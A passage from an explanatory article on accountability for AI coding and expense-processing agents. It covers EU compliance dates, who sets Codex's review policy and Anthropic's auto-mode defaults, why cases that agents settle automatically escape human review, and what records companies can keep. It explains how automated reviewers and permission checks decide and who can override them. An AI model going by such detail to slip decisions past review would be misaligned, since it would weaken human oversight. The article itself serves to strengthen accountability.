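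These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An ordinary expense system would probably not count as high-risk.

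### Who answers for a case that nobody saw?

Several parties may set the threshold for a single agent. OpenAI writes Codex's default review policy, a company can replace part of it, and users can add their own rules, but the company's rules take precedence. A user can ask Codex to retry an action that the reviewer refused, but the reviewer may refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. In that case, the user is not the final arbiter, even though the agent is working on the user's task.

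Suppliers can also change the threshold by changing a default. When Anthropic made auto mode standard on several plans, the automatic check took over decisions from users who had never chosen a mode. Company administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, so users also have to notice when one is coming.

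The arbiter has no chance to correct a wrong outcome when the agents agree or the case is settled automatically. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises assigning responsibility only where someone has control. She also distinguishes a review that only records an objection from one that can stop the action. By this standard, responsibility for a case that was never escalated should fall on whoever could have sent it to a person but chose a rule that did not.

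The Gradient Institute recommends making these assignments before anything goes wrong, because harm can result from many individually reasonable steps by different agents. In the expense company, the finance director might be responsible for the threshold, the engineering manager for whether the router applies it correctly, and the head of audit for checking agreed claims. Each would need the authority to change their part of the system.

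The company also needs records of what the router did. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's name, reasons and decision time, but these don't exist for a claim that nobody reviewed. For each automatic decision, the company could instead record the agents' first answers, the rule and threshold that applied, and who approved that rule and threshold. If an employee later challenges a rejected claim, the company can then find out why nobody reviewed it and who accepted that risk.
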